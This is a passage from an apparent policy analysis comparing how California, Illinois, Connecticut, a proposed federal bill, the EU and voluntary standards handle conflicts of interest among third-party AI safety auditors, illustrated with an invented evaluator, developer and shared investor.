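The legislature weakened the bill's conflict rules before passing it. The 2025 version described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* barred auditors from having any financial interest in the client beyond payment for the audit. An earlier version also made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before taking a job with the client. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit, so they could seek one as soon as it ends. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead.

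### Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) goes further than either California law by making audits compulsory. From 2028, AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an outside auditor every year. The act bans contingent payment and forbids the audit if either side has "a financial interest in the other party". The auditor has a right to all the materials it reasonably needs, which reduces the developer's control over access.

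The audit covers whether the developer has complied with the law and its own published safety framework. It doesn't have to establish whether a particular model is safe, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass.

The law doesn't define "financial interest". The phrase clearly includes shares, but it's less clear whether it includes Alder's $3 million contract for the monitoring tool. The law lets developers pay an auditor "for its services" but doesn't specify whether that means only the audit. Gray Swan, which sells both testing and protection to developers, would face the same uncertainty. Cedar probably falls outside the ban, because neither Alder nor Birch owns any part of the other.

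The required disclosures have a similar gap. The audit report must describe how the auditor manages conflicts of interest and list any conflicts of the people who worked on the audit, but it need not list the firm's own. Alder would have to report an employee who owned $1,000 of Birch shares, but could leave out Cedar's $3 billion.

A separate ownership clause comes closer to identifying common investors. From January 2027, a large private developer must tell the state who owns 5 per cent or more of it, and who did in the past five years. Birch would have to name Cedar. But auditors have no matching duty, so these disclosures would not show whether Cedar also owned part of an auditor.

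Publicly listed developers have to name only those who own at least half the company. Anthropic, now listed, will probably have nobody to name. Federal securities rules already make most investors with more than 5 per cent of a listed company identify themselves, so this gap matters less than it seems, but the names of Alder's owners would still be missing.

The Illinois attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest developers covered, $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The law sets no penalty for an auditor who hides a conflict of interest. Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering the law, and legislators could later raise a public fund to pay auditors in the same way.

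### Connecticut

Connecticut's governor signed HB 5222 on 2 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *CT HB05222* (2026). The law creates a pilot programme for up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs), running from October 2027 to March 2031. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) requires applicants to submit their policies for avoiding conflicts of interest. The state can remove an IVO that is not "an independent third-party entity", but the law doesn't define that phrase. It also sets no rules on an IVO's owners, fees or other business, and doesn't forbid payment that depends on the result.

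*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses "third party" to mean anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys a system. An employee in another department of the same company could meet that definition. That degree of separation may be enough for finding ordinary mistakes, but the definition doesn't address who profits from the result.

Connecticut also asks each applicant to propose its own definition of acceptable risk. If the state approved five different definitions, a developer could pick the easiest, as banks did with credit ratings. The developer could then use approval under that definition as evidence if someone sued over an injury or property damage. The state must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028. The law's suggested criteria for researchers include industry participation and economic growth, but not whether the IVOs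 stayed independent.

### The proposed federal law

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July. An under secretary would license and oversee IVOs, according to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). BillTrack50 reports that the bill would require annual independent audits of large developers, and that very large ones would also need assessments by a licensed IVO. These assessments would be every six months, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

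PolicyRisk's *HR9925* puts the threshold for very large developers at $5 billion in revenue. It also notes that licences would come with conflict-of-interest rules, and that the Government Accountability Office would monitor whether there were enough IVOs. This monitoring matters because strict rules could leave a developer with no eligible evaluator. Licensing suits conflicts like Alder's better than a short list of bans does, because an official can ask who owns an evaluator and what else it sells before approving it. How Alder would fare depends on the conflict rules.

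LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Kalkar and colleagues still counted it among the proposals in November. Unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a separate framework. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) highlights its plan for the government to take part in testing. Government testers would not need a fee from Birch or share an investor with it.

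An Ohio bill from December 2025 has the broadest independence requirement. According to Kalkar and colleagues, an organisation seeking a voluntary licence would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, not just of one client. Alder would probably fail, but so might many evaluators with useful experience.

### The European Union

The most detailed of the legal rules come from a law that was not written for AI developers. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. Article 37 bars auditors from having any conflict of interest with the company or with "any legal person connected to" it. Three rules make this more specific:

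- An auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards.
- An auditor may not audit the same company for more than ten years in a row.
- The fee may not depend on the result.

If Birch ran a large enough platform, the first rule would disqualify Alder from auditing anything related to its monitoring tool. Cancelling the contract the day before the audit would not lift the disqualification. The audit report must also include a declaration of interests, which would give Alder a reason to disclose its connection to Cedar. But Article 37 doesn't mention common investors or specify how close a connection between two companies has to be to count.

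In July 2025, the EU published a separate code of practice for developers of the most advanced AI models. Signing it is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories are expected to use independent outside evaluators for models with the most serious risks, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they search properly and find no qualified evaluator.

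The code describes independent evaluators as free of financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. California's criteria mention only operational and management dependence. On a strict reading, the code would rule Alder out because 40 per cent of its income comes from Birch, but the code sets no percentage at which dependence begins. It also covers only the evaluator's ties to the developer, not investors who own part of both.

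### Two voluntary standards

AEF-1, a standard that the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. It requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence on the company they assess. The forum is a group of evaluation organisations, so its members helped write the rules for their own work.

How much this disclosure helps depends on what the evaluator counts. If Alder reported only the audit fee, readers would see 10 per cent of its income and miss the other 30 per cent. Even if Alder counted every payment, the disclosure could still omit Cedar, because an evaluator can share an investor with a developer without depending on the developer for money.

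*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter system. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, keep registers of conflicts, and accept limits on the other services they sell to companies they audit. People who move between an AI company and an auditor, in either direction, would face a cooling-off period. This would fill the gap in AB 1405, which restricts people who have recently left the client but not auditors who join it after the audit.

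They also propose standard terms of engagement, so that a developer can't shop around for an auditor who accepts less access or weaker publication rights. Auditors would choose their own measures, and companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. A developer could still prefer an auditor whose methods tend to give good results, so Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to having companies pay their own auditors. They want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American accounting oversight board, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

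Several of the 48 authors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, and more auditing would increase demand for their services. But the proposed limits on other services would restrict what some of these organisations could sell, such as Apollo's monitoring tool, which is much like Alder's. The limits are therefore more credible than the general call for more audits.

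### The invented evaluator under each rule

The table assumes that each measure applies to Birch and that Alder's fee doesn't depend on its findings.

| Measure | $1 million audit fee | $3 million monitoring contract | Cedar's shares in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Allows at market rates | Allows if it doesn't affect judgement | Allows if they don't affect judgement |
| California AB 1405 | Allows if reasonable | Forbids if Alder would audit its own work | Forbids if likely to impair independence |
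| Illinois SB 315 | Allows | Unclear | Allows, but Birch must name Cedar to the state |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Depends on licensing rules | Depends on licensing rules | Depends on licensing rules |
| EU Digital Services Act | Allows | Forbids if related to the audit | Forbids if they create a conflict of interest |
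| EU code of practice | Allows unless Alder becomes dependent | Allows unless Alder becomes dependent | No specific rule |
| AEF-1 | Requires disclosure of dependence | Requires disclosure of dependence | No clear duty to disclose |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Requires disclosure | Requires disclosure and limits such sales | Requires disclosure if they count as a financial relationship |

Legislators have dealt most clearly with contingent payment, which SB 813, SB 315 and the Digital Services Act all forbid. They have done less about an evaluator's wish to keep its customers, although a $3 million contract that Birch can cancel at any time may influence Alder more than a bonus would.

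### Do the rules reach common ownership?

Most of the rules cover direct payments and other ties between the evaluator and the developer. None of the measures in force specifically restricts an investor who owns part of both. AB 1405 and the Digital Services Act have general clauses that could apply to Cedar, but someone would first have to discover what Cedar owns, and a regulator or court would then have to interpret the clauses that way.

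The easiest improvement would be to make evaluators name everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of them, as Illinois already requires of private developers. An official could then check the two lists for shared owners in a few minutes. SB 813 requires IVOs to report annually any changes in their funding that bear on their independence, so California could add ownership to that report.

Banning evaluators from sharing any investor with the developer would go too far. Index funds hold small stakes in most large listed companies, so such a ban could stop almost any listed firm from auditing a listed developer. Regulators could instead look at how much influence an investor has over the evaluator and how much it would lose if the developer did badly. Cedar owns a fifth of Alder, which is often enough for a seat on the board, and has 300 times as much money in Birch. An index fund with 1 per cent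 of each company would be a much smaller concern.

A rule about shareholders would still miss nonprofit evaluators, which have donors instead. Jaan Tallinn, for example, is reportedly SaferAI's main funder and has invested in Anthropic, which SaferAI rates. A better rule would cover anyone who provides a large part of an evaluator's funding, through shares or donations, and owns a substantial stake in a company it assesses.
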